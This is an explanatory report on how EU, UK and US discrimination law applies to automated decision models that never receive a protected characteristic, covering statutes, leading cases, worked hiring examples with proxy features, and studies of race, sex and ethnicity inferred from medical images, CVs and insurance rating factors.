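# Direct and indirect discrimination by automated decisions that never use the protected characteristic

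## What direct and indirect discrimination are, and what turns on the difference

Discrimination law forbids employers, lenders, landlords, public bodies and certain others to disadvantage people for traits such as sex, race, age, religion and disability, known as protected characteristics. EU and UK law recognise two main forms of discrimination. Direct discrimination means treating a person less favourably because of a protected characteristic. Indirect discrimination means applying one rule to everybody when the rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage and the decision-maker cannot justify it. United States law has two similar doctrines, disparate treatment and disparate impact. All four concepts developed around human decision-makers, and courts now have to apply them to software.

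Suppose an employer chooses whom to interview using a blind statistical model, meaning one that does not receive any applicant's sex as an input. Each applicant has a score for likely success in the job, and among applicants with the same score the model rejects more women than men. A rejected woman could claim direct discrimination, arguing that the employer in effect holds women to a higher standard and turned her down because of her sex. Or she could claim indirect discrimination, accepting that the employer applied the same neutral procedure to everyone but objecting to its results. The employer has far more room to defend itself against the indirect claim, even though the facts are the same.

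### The statutory definitions

*Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* (Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues, 2023) lists four main EU directives on discrimination, which each member state must write into its own law. The one on sex discrimination at work is *Directive 2006/54/EC* (2006). Under its Article 2, direct discrimination occurs where "one person is treated less favourably on grounds of sex than another" in a comparable situation. Indirect discrimination occurs where "an apparently neutral provision, criterion or practice" would put one sex at a particular disadvantage compared with the other, unless a legitimate aim objectively justifies it and the means are "appropriate and necessary". Article 14 expressly applies both prohibitions to selection criteria and recruitment conditions. *Council Directive 2004/113/EC* (2004) repeats the two definitions for goods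 and services. The directives cover race or ethnic origin, sex, religion or belief, disability, age and sexual orientation in employment, but for goods and services, they cover only race or ethnic origin and sex.

The United Kingdom has put nine characteristics into one statute, the *Equality Act 2010*. They are sex, race, age, disability, religion or belief, sexual orientation, gender reassignment, pregnancy and maternity, and marriage and civil partnership. Under section 13, A discriminates directly against B by treating B less favourably than A treats or would treat others, "because of a protected characteristic". Section 19 defines the indirect form by four conditions:

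- A applies, or would apply, the provision, criterion or practice to people who do not share B's characteristic.
- It puts, or would put, people who do share it at a particular disadvantage.
- It puts, or would put, B at that disadvantage.
- A cannot show it to be "a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim".

*Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964* is the central employment statute in the United States and covers race, colour, religion, sex and national origin. Section 703(a) makes it unlawful to refuse to hire someone, or otherwise to discriminate, "because of" one of these characteristics. Under section 703(k), a claimant must demonstrate that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact. The employer then loses unless it demonstrates that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". A claimant can also win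 by pointing to an alternative practice that the employer refuses to adopt.

### The elements of each claim

Less favourable treatment concerns an individual. Being rejected for a job is enough to count as such treatment, and good overall hiring figures for women do not by themselves defeat one woman's claim.

The harder element is the ground, the link between the treatment and the characteristic. It causes most of the trouble with a blind model, because the model is not given the person's sex or religion. According to the official explanatory notes to the *Equality Act 2010*, direct discrimination occurs where the characteristic is the reason for the treatment. Under the same notes, this also covers someone whom the decision-maker wrongly believes to have the characteristic, and someone who associates with a person who has it. On the face of it, software that wrongly infers a person's religion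 can therefore still expose its user to a claim of direct discrimination.

Both systems require a comparator, someone of another group in a comparable situation. The comparator may be hypothetical, so it is enough that a man would have fared better. In the UK, section 23 also requires that there be "no material difference" between the two cases. In the hiring example, a man and a woman with the same score seem comparable, but they may differ in another input, such as a break in employment. The employer will argue that the break explains the result, while the claimant will argue that her sex counted against her through the break, and the statute's wording does not settle which of them is right.

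A claimant alleging indirect discrimination must identify a provision, criterion or practice. Kelly-Lyth (2023), in *Algorithmic discrimination at work*, sees no difficulty in treating the use of an algorithm as one, and compares it to setting a written test that a particular group tends to fail. A criterion is neutral as long as it applies to everyone. In *Kalliri*, the EU's Court of Justice considered a minimum height of 1.70 metres for police recruits, which excluded a large majority of women. It held that the rule was not direct discrimination, because selection did not depend explicitly on sex, but that it fell under indirect discrimination. Title VII requires claimants to identify the challenged practice more precisely, unless they cannot separate the elements of the decision process for analysis. That exception could matter a good deal for an opaque model.

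Showing particular disadvantage means comparing groups. *Formalising Anti-Discrimination Law in Automated Decision Systems* (Sargeant and Magnusson, 2025) explains that in the UK the rule need not harm every member of the group, and the claimant need not prove why it harms the group. Since January 2024, section 19A has also let people outside the group sue if the rule puts them at substantively the same disadvantage. For example, a father who left work to raise children could challenge a rule against career breaks even though most of the people it excludes are mothers.

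### Where the indirect form came from

The concept goes back to an American case about a power station. Until 1965 the Duke Power Company openly confined Black workers at its Dan River plant in North Carolina to the Labor Department, where the best-paid jobs paid less than the worst-paid jobs in the other departments. On 2 July 1965, the day Title VII took effect, the company began requiring new employees to have a high school diploma and pass two aptitude tests to work in any other department. Neither requirement mentioned race, but the 1960 census showed that 34 per cent of white men in North Carolina had finished high school, against 12 per cent of Black men. In another case the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces Title VII, had found that 58 per cent of white candidates and 6 per cent of Black candidates passed a set of tests that included these two.

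The court of appeals found no breach on this point because it found no discriminatory purpose. The Supreme Court reversed that ruling in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co* (1971). Chief Justice Burger wrote that the Act covers practices that are "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation". He did not accuse the company of bad faith, and noted that it paid two-thirds of the tuition for employees who wanted to finish school. But good intent did not excuse requirements that held a minority back and did not measure ability to do the job. The company had adopted both requirements without any meaningful study of whether they predicted performance, and white employees hired before the diploma rule had continued to work satisfactorily and earn promotions. The Court held that the employer had to show that a requirement had a manifest relationship to the job.

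The Court traced the gap in results to the inferior education that Black people in the state had received in segregated schools. A diploma therefore carried information about race even though the company's rule did not mention race. The inputs of a blind model can also carry information about a protected characteristic.

Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991. In *Understanding United States anti-discrimination law*, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan describe two ideas behind the doctrine. One is to detect well-hidden intentional discrimination, which fits a company that introduces tests on the day the ban on discrimination takes effect. The other, distributive idea is to reduce unequal outcomes that nobody can justify. They report that the distributive side has weakened over the years. If the doctrine is meant to detect intent, showing that engineers built a model in good faith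 nearly answers the claim, but their good faith is irrelevant if the aim is to reduce unjustified inequality.

American law influenced European law, according to *Price discrimination, algorithmic decision-making, and European non-discrimination law* (2025). The Court of Justice introduced the concept of indirect discrimination in *Bilka-Kaufhaus* in 1986, where a company admitted only full-time workers to its pension scheme. The Court reasoned that if far more women than men worked part-time, excluding part-time workers was sex discrimination unless the company could explain this by objectively justified factors unrelated to sex.

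### What classification changes

The largest consequence of the distinction is that an employer can defend a rule against an indirect discrimination claim by showing that it is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. This defence is generally unavailable for direct discrimination, so a directly discriminatory algorithm will usually be unlawful whatever its merits, as Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues (2024) stress in *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination*. The exceptions are narrow. A characteristic may be a genuine occupational requirement, as when a women's clothing brand recruits only women to model its clothes, and both EU and UK law allow an employer to justify direct age discrimination.

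Direct and indirect discrimination differ most clearly in how the law treats predictive accuracy, which may help to justify an indirect disadvantage but does not excuse a direct one. Accuracy is often the first defence a developer can offer for a model. In Sargeant and Magnusson's account, however, direct discrimination covers less favourable treatment even where the groups truly differ in risk, ability or merit. For example, insurers in the EU could use actuarial data to set premiums by sex until 2012, when the practice ended because of a Court of Justice ruling that did not depend on the data being wrong.

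| | Direct discrimination (EU, UK) | Indirect discrimination (EU, UK) | Disparate treatment (US) | Disparate impact (US) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does intent matter? | No | No | Yes, unless the employer classifies openly by group | No |
| Are statistics necessary? | No | Useful but not essential | No | Normally, to show unequal selection rates |
| Can the employer justify it? | Generally not; narrow exceptions for occupational requirements and age | Yes, by a legitimate aim and proportionate means | Not by business necessity; narrow exception for occupational qualifications, never for race | Yes, if the practice is job related and consistent with business necessity |
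| What must the claimant prove? | Facts that suggest less favourable treatment on the protected ground | Facts that suggest a particular disadvantage to the group | That the characteristic was a motivating factor | That a particular practice causes the disparity, or that the employer refused a less discriminatory alternative |

It is generally agreed that indirect discrimination does not require intent. Acas, the UK's workplace advice and conciliation service, tells employers that they may discriminate in this way without meaning to. According to Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues, the choice between the two categories affects how the burden of inequality is divided among decision-makers, potential victims and society at large. If the claim is for direct discrimination, the employer must give up a useful predictor, but if it is for indirect discrimination and the employer justifies the rule,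 the disadvantaged group bears the loss.

### Why direct discrimination is not disparate treatment

Direct discrimination in European law covers more cases than disparate treatment in American law, because it requires no moral wrongdoing, whereas disparate treatment is a doctrine about intentional discrimination. Writing on algorithmic fairness often mistakenly treats these two terms as equivalent. The UK courts have said that a claimant does not have to show a hostile or malicious motive. The Court of Justice has held, for example, that refusing to hire a woman because she is pregnant is direct sex discrimination, whether or not the employer meant to disadvantage women. Title VII also protects pregnant workers, but through an express clause that defines "because of sex" to include pregnancy.

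The burden of proof also differs between EU and American law. Under Article 19 of the EU's employment directive on sex discrimination, once a claimant establishes facts from which a court may presume direct or indirect discrimination, the employer must prove that there was none. In the usual American framework for circumstantial evidence, a qualified applicant first shows that the employer rejected her and then kept the post open or gave it to someone outside her group. The employer must then offer a legitimate reason, which the applicant must prove is a pretext.

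This mistake has affected the advice developers receive. Sargeant and Magnusson argue that computer scientists often recommend deleting protected characteristics because of the American focus on a model's inputs. UK law does not generally ban knowing or considering a characteristic, so deleting it may be unnecessary. They also argue that deletion may not protect the developer, since a court can find direct discrimination in a criterion that corresponds exactly to the characteristic. Indirect discrimination and disparate impact also differ, though less sharply. In their view, the UK's indirect discrimination is broader than disparate impact and easier to prove, and a claimant who challenges a state's laws under the US Constitution's equal protection clause cannot rely on disparate impact.

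### The technical terms

In this report, a machine-learning model is a formula that a computer fits to past cases. Its inputs, called features, are facts such as qualifications, years of experience and the words in a CV. The outcome it predicts, such as whether a recruit won promotion, is called the label. During training, the computer adjusts the formula until its predictions match the labels of past cases as closely as possible. The trained model then gives each new applicant a score, often an estimated probability of the good outcome, and the decision depends on whether that score reaches a set threshold.

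Sargeant and Magnusson write the features as *x*, the label as *y* and the model's estimate of the probability of *y* given *x* as *p̂*(*y* | *x*). On their account, a rational decision-maker picks the action with the highest expected utility. Suppose an employer gains *b* from a recruit who succeeds, loses *c* from one who fails, and neither gains nor loses by rejecting. Recruiting someone with success probability *p* then has higher expected utility than rejecting them when *pb* is greater than (1 − *p*)*c*, or equivalently when *p* is above the threshold *c*/(*b* + *c*). The threshold does not depend on sex, so if the employer decides on the model's estimate alone, two people with the same estimate get the same decision.

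The puzzle arises when a further rule combines the score with other inputs. Those inputs can raise or lower the score a person needs, so if they correlate with sex, women may face a higher cutoff than men even though nobody set separate cutoffs for men and women.

Labels need as much care as features. Kelly-Lyth imagines an employer that trains a model on previously successful applications to give applicants a "suitability score". The model favours slow speech, active verbs and certain sports, and it is accurate in that high scorers go on to earn good appraisals and quick promotion. But managers decide appraisals and promotions, and if they favour men, a model that matches its labels very well can reproduce that preference.

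### The belief that removal is enough

A common view is that removing the protected characteristic from the features rules out direct discrimination and leaves a disadvantaged group with an indirect claim, which the employer may be able to justify. It seems that a decision can hardly be "on grounds of" sex if sex was not among the facts that produced it, and the ruling on the police height rule appears to confirm this. *Directly Discriminatory Algorithms* (Adams-Prassl, Binns and Kelly-Lyth, 2022) reports a "broad consensus" among lawyers that algorithmic bias is principally a matter of indirect discrimination, but argues that this narrow focus is legally flawed.

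An example from Kelly-Lyth's article illustrates their case. An employer that deducts five points from every applicant who attended a girls' school discriminates directly, whatever the person adding up the points was thinking. She argues that an employer does the same if it uses a model that scores the name of a girls' school lower than that of a boys' school. Neither system uses sex as a feature, so removing sex from the data does not always rule out direct discrimination. But the Court of Justice treated the height rule, which also excluded most women, as indirect discrimination. Many of the features that employers feed into models fall between these two examples. Classifying such a model requires knowing what it computes from its inputs and what a court will accept as the reason for a decision that no person made.

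## How a model can apply different cutoffs to groups it is never told about

A model's inputs, alone or together, can reveal a protected characteristic that the model is never given. Computer scientists call this redundant encoding. Let *z* be an applicant's sex and *x* everything else in the application. If some calculation *g* recovers sex from the rest, so that *z* = *g*(*x*), then any rule *f*(*x*, *z*) that uses sex can be rewritten as *f*(*x*, *g*(*x*)), which depends on *x* alone and gives every applicant the same decision.

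Suppose an employer wants to hire men who score at least 60 and women who score at least 70. With *z* equal to 1 for women and 0 for men, the rule is to hire anyone whose score is at least 60 + 10*z*. If the employer removes sex from the data but keeps a feature *w* that is 1 for every woman and 0 for every man, hiring anyone who scores at least 60 + 10*w* selects the same people. A developer who reads the formula will see a ten-point penalty on *w* and no mention of sex. With text or images, there may be no single feature like *w*, because the model can infer sex by combining hundreds of inputs that each reveal very little about it.

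Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017) argue in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* that the rewritten rule should be no less suspect as disparate treatment than the original. They accept that perfect redundancy is unlikely and treat it as a limiting case. They think partial encoding, where the other inputs reveal the characteristic for most people but not all, is common wherever discrimination is a concern.

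The algebra proves only that such a rule exists. Whether a model trained only for accuracy will learn it depends on the labels.

### When training for accuracy produces two cutoffs

Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for jobs. Their scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, with ten men and ten women for every point. Past recruiters hired men who scored at least 60 and women who scored at least 70, so 400 men and 300 women got jobs. The employer now trains a model to predict those decisions without giving it the applicants' sex.

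If the score is the only input, the model can apply only one cutoff, and any cutoff will conflict with at least 100 past decisions. At 60, the model hires the 100 women between 60 and 70 whom the recruiters rejected. At 70, it rejects the 100 men in the same range whom they hired, and at 65 it gets 50 women and 50 men wrong. Its accuracy therefore cannot exceed 95 per cent. Any feature that helps to separate the women from the men in this range will remove some of those errors, so training will tend to make the model use it. This can happen without anyone intending it or noticing that the feature is related to sex.

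Had the recruiters hired everyone who scored 60 or more, the score alone would predict all 2,000 decisions, and giving weight to a feature correlated with sex would not improve the predictions. A model therefore learns two cutoffs only if it has an input that reveals sex and the labels differ between men and women with the same score. The labels can differ because the recruiters were biased, or because there is a real difference in the outcome, as in motor insurance, where sex helped to predict which young drivers would make claims.

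Amazon's abandoned CV-screening tool is the best-known case of the first kind. Amazon trained it on records from a period when the company recruited mostly men, and the tool learned to mark down terms and experiences that were more common among women (Leininger, Veit and colleagues, 2026, *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*).

### Three hiring systems

System A receives the score and a feature that matches sex perfectly. It learns a cutoff of 70 for people with the feature and 60 for people without it, and it reproduces all 2,000 past decisions. It hires 400 men and 300 women, so the selection rates are 40 and 30 per cent. The impact ratio, the women's rate divided by the men's, is 0.75.

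System B has a weaker feature. It is present for 900 of the women and 100 of the men, so guessing sex from it would be right nine times out of ten. Within each sex, it is unrelated to the score. Among people with the feature who score between 60 and 70, the recruiters rejected 90 women and hired 10 men, so rejecting everyone matches 90 of the 100 past decisions. Among people without the feature in the same range, they hired 90 men and rejected 10 women, so hiring everyone is the better prediction. The learner again sets a cutoff of 70 for people with the feature and 60 for those without it. This contradicts only 20 past decisions, compared with 100 under a single cutoff.

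The totals follow from these two cutoffs:

- Of the 900 men without the feature, 40 per cent reach 60, which makes 360. Of the 100 men with it, 30 per cent reach 70, which makes 30. System B hires 390 men.
- Of the 900 women with the feature, 30 per cent reach 70, which makes 270. Of the 100 women without it, 40 per cent reach 60, which makes 40. System B hires 310 women.

The impact ratio is 31 divided by 39, or 0.795. If everyone had faced the cutoff of 60, the employer would have hired 400 men and 400 women. The higher cutoff excludes 90 of those women and 10 of those men. The ten men are rejected because they share a feature with most of the women. Ten women without the feature are hired, though the old recruiters would have rejected them.

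The feature could be much less informative about sex and still lead to different cutoffs. If 600 women and 400 men had it, the learner would still do best with a cutoff of 70 for people with the feature and 60 for everyone else, because women would still be the majority of those with the feature in the disputed range. It would hire 360 men and 340 women, and would reject 60 women and 40 men because of the higher cutoff. As the feature becomes less informative, the gap between the sexes shrinks and men make up a larger share of those rejected because of the higher cutoff.

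An imperfect feature may also help explain why models sometimes reproduce only part of the bias in their training data. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (Huang and Hooker, 2026) cites work on microloans by Hu and colleagues (2025), in which models trained on biased human decisions were somewhat less biased than the humans, even without any correction for fairness. System B likewise narrows the old gap from 100 jobs to 80.

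Lipton and colleagues simulated data in which employers had hired purely on work experience, of which men had 11 years on average and women 5. They trained a model to bring the hiring rates of men and women closer together, using applicants' sex during training but withholding it when the model made its decisions. The model relied on hair length, which partly encoded sex but had no bearing on the job. As a result, it helped some long-haired men and rejected some short-haired women who would otherwise have been hired. Lohaus, Kleindessner and colleagues (2022) found in *Are Two Heads the Same as One?* that neural networks trained to equalise selection rates often do so by separating the groups internally.

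System C has no such feature and applies one cutoff of 60 to everyone. But the women's scores run only from 0 to 80, again evenly spread. A quarter of that range lies above 60, so the employer hires 250 women, compared with 400 men, which gives an impact ratio of 0.625.

| | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutoff | 70 with the feature, 60 without | 70 with the feature, 60 without | 60 for everyone |
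| Who has the feature | All women, no men | 900 women, 100 men | Not applicable |
| Men hired | 400 | 390 | 400 |
| Women hired | 300 | 310 | 250 |
| Impact ratio | 0.75 | 0.795 | 0.625 |
| Men hired among those scoring 60 to 70 | 100 of 100 | 90 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| Women hired among those scoring 60 to 70 | 0 of 100 | 10 of 100 | 125 of 125 |

Hiring totals, and the size of the gap between them, therefore do not show whether a system treats men and women with the same score differently. System C has the widest gap of the three, yet a man and a woman with the same score always get the same decision. System B has the narrowest gap, but among applicants who score between 60 and 70 it hires nine men in ten and one woman in ten. System A's totals of 400 men and 300 women could also come from a single cutoff of 60 if the women's scores ran from 0 to about 86.

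System C may still discriminate. The women may score lower because they have had less training, or because the score is based on appraisals by managers who underrate women. In the second case the score is biased, so the decisions are biased too, even though the cutoff is the same for everyone.

Hospital data show the same pattern as System C. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues, 2026) tested 117 models that detect findings such as pneumonia or a fracture in chest X-rays, each with one threshold for all patients. Within each of two hospitals, no model ranked one race group's images significantly more accurately than another's. But at the shared threshold, the rate of false alarms differed significantly by race in 107 models at one hospital and in 54 at the other. The median differences were 12 and 6 false alarms per 100 X-rays without the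 finding. This happens when one group's scores are higher overall, which makes the same threshold in effect stricter for some groups than for others. Training the underlying image models on racially balanced data did not change the result.

### Race and sex in medical images

Systems A and B depend on inputs that reveal the group, and some real inputs do. Neural networks can predict a patient's race from medical images, although radiologists generally assumed that nobody could tell it from an X-ray. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race. They measured success by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a model ranks a random member of a group above a random non-member. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. The networks reached 0.91 to 0.99 on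 X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 on chest CT scans and 0.81 on mammograms, including on images from hospitals that had supplied no training data.

The researchers then tried to find out what the networks were using to predict race. Body-mass index alone predicted it with an AUC of only 0.55, breast density combined with age reached 0.61, and a model that combined age, sex, disease and body build reached only 0.65. Removing the information about bone density made little difference. In most cases, one ninth of an X-ray was enough to predict race almost as well as the whole image, and the networks could still predict it to some extent from images shrunk to four pixels by four. The researchers could not identify any feature that explained the result, so a developer who wanted to remove race from these images would not know what to delete.

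Gichoya and colleagues set out to predict race, which an ordinary diagnostic model does not do. Askari and Golnari (2026) come closer to normal use in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*. They took three existing image models, left them unchanged, and tested whether a simple linear classifier could read patients' sex, race and age from the numbers each model uses to represent a chest X-ray. They found readable information about all three. Diagnostic tools are built from these representations, so a hospital that builds on such a model takes in information about sex and race that it never supplied. When Askari and Golnari erased most of the linearly readable information about the three characteristics, the rate at which the diagnostic tool called sick patients healthy differed less between age groups, which suggests that the tool had been relying on some of that information.

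### Sex and ethnicity in CVs

Employers who anonymise CVs usually remove names, photographs and stated sex or nationality, but the remaining text can still indicate a person's sex. In *Gender differences in resume language and gender gaps in salary expectations*, Qu, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied 6.9 million CVs that Chinese job seekers had posted in 2014 and 2015. Their model read only the summary of each person's work experience and predicted sex with 80 per cent accuracy, where guessing would give 50. Some of this accuracy came from the different jobs that men and women do, and it fell to 72 per cent after the researchers matched the two groups on occupation, degree and age. The remaining signal came from how people wrote. Women, for example, wrote shorter CVs with longer sentences and a more varied vocabulary. Sex was harder to predict for people with higher degrees.

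Large language models can make such inferences without special training. For *Small Changes, Big Impact*, a study set in Singapore, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) wrote 100 neutral CVs and produced 4,000 variants by adding languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies typical of men or women from four ethnic groups. They asked 18 language models to name the sex and ethnicity of each candidate. They scored the answers by F1, which penalises both wrong guesses and missed members of a group and equals 1 for a perfect result. The models scored between 0.925 and 0.997 for ethnicity and between 0.911 and 0.980 for sex. Languages revealed ethnicity, while hobbies and activities revealed sex. Real CVs would probably produce lower scores, because the researchers chose stereotypical markers, such as building custom PCs for men and baking for women.

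Deleting the languages line from a CV may not hide the applicant's background. Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Beyond the Name*, point out that Tan and colleagues removed the languages last, after the other markers had gone, and so never tested the other markers on their own. They wrote 620 Australian CVs that all listed English as the only language and varied only the prose about community work and interests. Nine language models still identified the intended background in 75.7 per cent of cases. With explicit cues, every model was right every time. With faint cues, the rate ranged from 8.6 per cent for the weakest model to 69 per cent for the strongest, so how much a CV reveals depends on the model as well as the text.

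The German experiment by Leininger and colleagues is the most troubling for anyone who relies on anonymisation, because the language models themselves added the information about gender. The researchers gave the models 30 anonymous job-seeker profiles and asked for a CV from each profile under 40 different names. They then deleted the names and neutralised gendered job titles. A simple classifier could still tell from individual words whether the name had been male or female, with 82.5 per cent accuracy for CVs written by ChatGPT and 87.7 per cent for those by Gemini. It needed about five to seven words on average. The most reliable was *Fachkraft*, a gender-neutral German word for a skilled worker, which the models used more often under women's names. Under men's names, ChatGPT tended to use *Fachmann* and Gemini *Profi*. The qualifications were identical, so the difference came entirely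 from the models' choice of words. An applicant who has a chatbot polish her CV could acquire a feature like System B's without having written it. The classifier could barely tell whether the name had been German or Turkish, with accuracy between 50 and 52 per cent for ChatGPT, Gemini and a mid-sized open model.

A model may be able to recover a characteristic without using it in its decisions, and testing for each takes different methods. Studies of CVs disagree about whether hiring models use it. Tan and colleagues found that the models favoured CVs with markers of Chinese and Caucasian men, although the qualifications were the same. Chen and Xiao found no detectable effect on screening, and put any common difference between minority and Anglo candidates below 0.13 points on a 100-point scale. But most of their models shortlisted every candidate, which left little room for a disparity to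 appear. There is strong evidence that ordinary inputs reveal a candidate's group, but much weaker evidence on how often hiring models use that information.

### Motor insurance after *Test-Achats*

Insurance is a rare case in which a court ordered a whole industry to stop using a protected characteristic that predicted the outcome. Article 5(1) of the EU's directive on goods and services barred insurers from using sex to set different premiums and benefits. Article 5(2) let member states keep an exemption where accurate actuarial data showed sex to be a determining factor in the risk. The Belgian consumer association Test-Achats and two men challenged the Belgian exemption. Schanze writes in *Injustice by Generalization* that the men had to pay more for life insurance than women did. HFW's *End to gender discrimination* reports that on 1 March 2011 the Court of Justice held that an exemption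 with no end date worked against the directive's aim of equal treatment. Since 21 December 2012, according to Germany's Federal Anti-Discrimination Agency, sex may no longer lead to different premiums or benefits.

Insurers kept their other rating factors, and many of these differ between men and women. European Commission guidelines allowed factors correlated with sex if they were true risk factors in their own right. The law firm Pinsent Masons warned insurers that charging builders more because they crash more often could be indirect discrimination, since most builders are men. It also warned that using shoe size as a direct stand-in for sex would be unlawful. A presentation to the Society of Actuaries in Ireland (2012) treated a high-performance engine as a fairly clear risk factor, but left open whether a discount for nurses would reflect the occupation or only the fact that most nurses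 are women.

In *How do unisex rating regulations affect gender differences in insurance premiums?*, Aseervatham, Lex and Spindler (2014) tried to measure how much of the old difference would survive through such factors. They used the 2011 contracts of one German motor insurer, covering about 24,600 men and 13,100 women. Men aged 21 to 25 paid €129 a year more than women of the same age with otherwise identical characteristics. The difference almost disappeared in middle age, when women aged 41 to 45 paid about €8 more than men. Women aged 71 to 75 paid about €37 more. Men aged 21 to 25 also had more powerful cars, with engines averaging 78 kilowatts, compared with 59 for women of that age.

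The researchers then compared two ways of removing sex from the price formula. The usual way is to delete the variable and re-estimate the formula, but engine power and other factors can then absorb part of the effect of sex. Pope and Sydnor's 2011 method is to estimate the formula with sex included, keep the weights for all the other factors, and charge everyone the average of the male and female price. Engine power then counts only for its own contribution to the premium. The proxy effect is any difference between the two sets of prices.

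The two methods gave almost identical prices for drivers in the middle age groups. Prices diverged for young and old drivers, most of all for young women, where simple deletion left part of the difference between the sexes in place. An insurer could easily increase this effect by letting the weight of engine power or mileage vary with the driver's age. In a separate simulation, a correlation of 0.6 between the banned variable and a permitted one preserved about 30 per cent of the original gap. The strongest correlation with sex in the insurer's data was only about 0.3, for engine power among drivers aged 21 to 25, which probably explains why the proxy effect was small for most people.

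Removing sex from the formula reduced its fit to actual premiums by less than 1 per cent. Aseervatham and colleagues read this as a sign that other variables were filling in for sex. But the insurer had charged most middle-aged men and women nearly the same, so the fit would have changed little for them in any case. The comparison of the two methods is better evidence, but it is still a prediction from prices before the ban and does not show what insurers charged afterwards. Schanze quotes an early report on actual tariffs, headlined "More expensive for all", from the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* of January 2013.

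Huang and Hooker analysed premiums that 34 car insurers in Illinois actually quoted. At every insurer, premiums were between $34 and $158 a year higher in areas with mostly minority residents than in white areas of comparable risk. At 16 of the insurers, the apparent effect of a rating factor also changed substantially once the analysis took race into account, as one would expect if that factor was partly a proxy for race. Because the data describe postal areas and rely on estimates of race, Huang and Hooker present the figures as an illustration of their method and not as a judgement on any one company.

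## Whether the criterion itself stands in for the group

A woman who claims direct discrimination by a blind model has to connect her rejection with a characteristic the model never received. One way is to examine only the criterion the model applied. If an employer turns away everyone who is pregnant, the rule can exclude only women, whether or not the application form has a box for sex. Lawyers call this inherent direct discrimination. *Algorithmic discrimination* (Kelly-Lyth, 2025) quotes Lord Mance, who wrote in a 2009 UK case about a school's admissions policy that direct discrimination can arise from a ground that is "inherently racial", however worthy the motive, or from a reason that is "subjectively racial". A claimant who relies on the criterion need not prove anyone's state of mind, which helps when software made the decision.

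*Directly Discriminatory Algorithms*, by Adams-Prassl, Binns and Kelly-Lyth, makes the general case that some forms of bias in widely used algorithms might be direct discrimination, even when the algorithm never uses the protected characteristic. Such bias is usually treated as indirect discrimination. Weerts and colleagues acknowledge that this has a practical advantage, because a court that looks only at a system's effects can avoid hard questions about what caused them. But the system's owner may then justify those effects. For example, a ride-hailing company whose facial recognition makes more errors for some groups could argue that it has no other feasible way to keep passengers safe.

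The argument covers only some models that never use the protected characteristic. How many depends on how closely a criterion must be linked to that characteristic, which courts have decided case by case without settling on a reliable test.

### Pregnancy, pension age and marriage

In June 1981 Elisabeth Dekker, who was pregnant, applied for a job as an instructor at a Dutch youth training centre. According to Inclusive Employers, a British diversity consultancy, the centre considered her the best candidate but did not hire her, saying it could not afford both her maternity pay and a replacement. The Court of Justice ruled in 1990 that this was direct sex discrimination, even though most women who apply for jobs are not pregnant. According to *Case C-177/88 Dekker*, a summary in the Estonian human rights guide Inimõiguste giid, the Court reasoned that only women can be refused a job because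 of pregnancy, and that the cost of employing a pregnant woman does not justify refusing her.

The US Supreme Court had reached the opposite result in *General Electric v. Gilbert* (1976), which Kelly-Lyth contrasts with *Dekker*. The Court allowed a company's disability plan to exclude pregnancy, partly because the people who were not pregnant included women as well as men. Congress overturned the result two years later by adding the pregnancy clause to Title VII. The two courts disagreed, as the later cases also do, about whether it is enough that everyone a rule hurts is a woman, or whether the rule must also separate women in general from men.

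In *James v Eastleigh Borough Council*, the council gave free entry to its swimming pool to anyone who had reached the state pension age, then 60 for women and 65 for men. Mr and Mrs James were both 61, so she swam free and he had to pay. According to a summary of the case, the Court of Appeal looked for the council's subjective reason and found that it had not treated Mr James less favourably on the ground of his sex. The House of Lords reversed that decision in 1990. According to XpertHR's *Sex discrimination*, the crucial question was whether he would have received the same treatment but for his sex, and the council's intention and motive were irrelevant.

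Parliament set the pension ages, and the council adopted them. A rule that looks neutral can therefore include a distinction that somebody else drew, and a model can do the same if one of its inputs is, say, entitlement to a state pension. The council also charged women under 60, so the rule separated the sexes perfectly only among people aged 60 to 64. The House of Lords was therefore in effect comparing people of the same age.

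In *Maruko* (2008), a pension fund for German theatres refused Tadao Maruko a widower's pension because he and his late partner had been in a registered partnership, the only legal union then open to two men in Germany, rather than married. The Court of Justice held that this was direct discrimination on grounds of sexual orientation if national law put surviving partners in a comparable position to surviving spouses. Weerts and colleagues conclude from this that a credit-scoring model that uses marriage to predict who will repay is inherently discriminatory where same-sex couples cannot marry.

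### Country of birth and religious dress

A Danish lender asked loan applicants for different documents depending on whether they were born inside or outside the EU and the associated EFTA countries. Ismar Huskic, who was from what is now Bosnia and Herzegovina and had lived in Denmark since 1993, complained of discrimination on grounds of ethnic origin. In *Jyske Finans* (2017), the Court of Justice of the European Union did not accept that birthplace stood in for ethnicity. Weerts and colleagues quote two of the Court's reasons. Ethnic origin depends on a number of factors, some of them subjective, so country of birth alone cannot justify a general presumption about it. A court also cannot presume that each state has only one ethnic origin. *The definition of discrimination*, a report on Danish law, adds that the Court did not find indirect discrimination either.

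In a presentation on EU discrimination law, Farkas asks whether the Court went too far in this ruling, and quotes its Advocate General's opinion that one can learn "surprisingly little" about a person's ethnic origin from their place of birth. The difficulty is that if ethnic origin always depends on many factors, no single input can stand in for it, however well it predicts ethnicity in practice. The Court of Justice of the European Union (2025) considered a Danish housing law that covered areas where, among other conditions, "immigrants from non-Western countries and their descendants" had made up more than half the residents for five years. The Court repeated that one factor in isolation, such as nationality or country of birth, does not determine a person's ethnic group. That wording may leave room for a claim against a model that combines birthplace with languages, names and schools,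 since together these come much closer to the many factors the Court has in mind.

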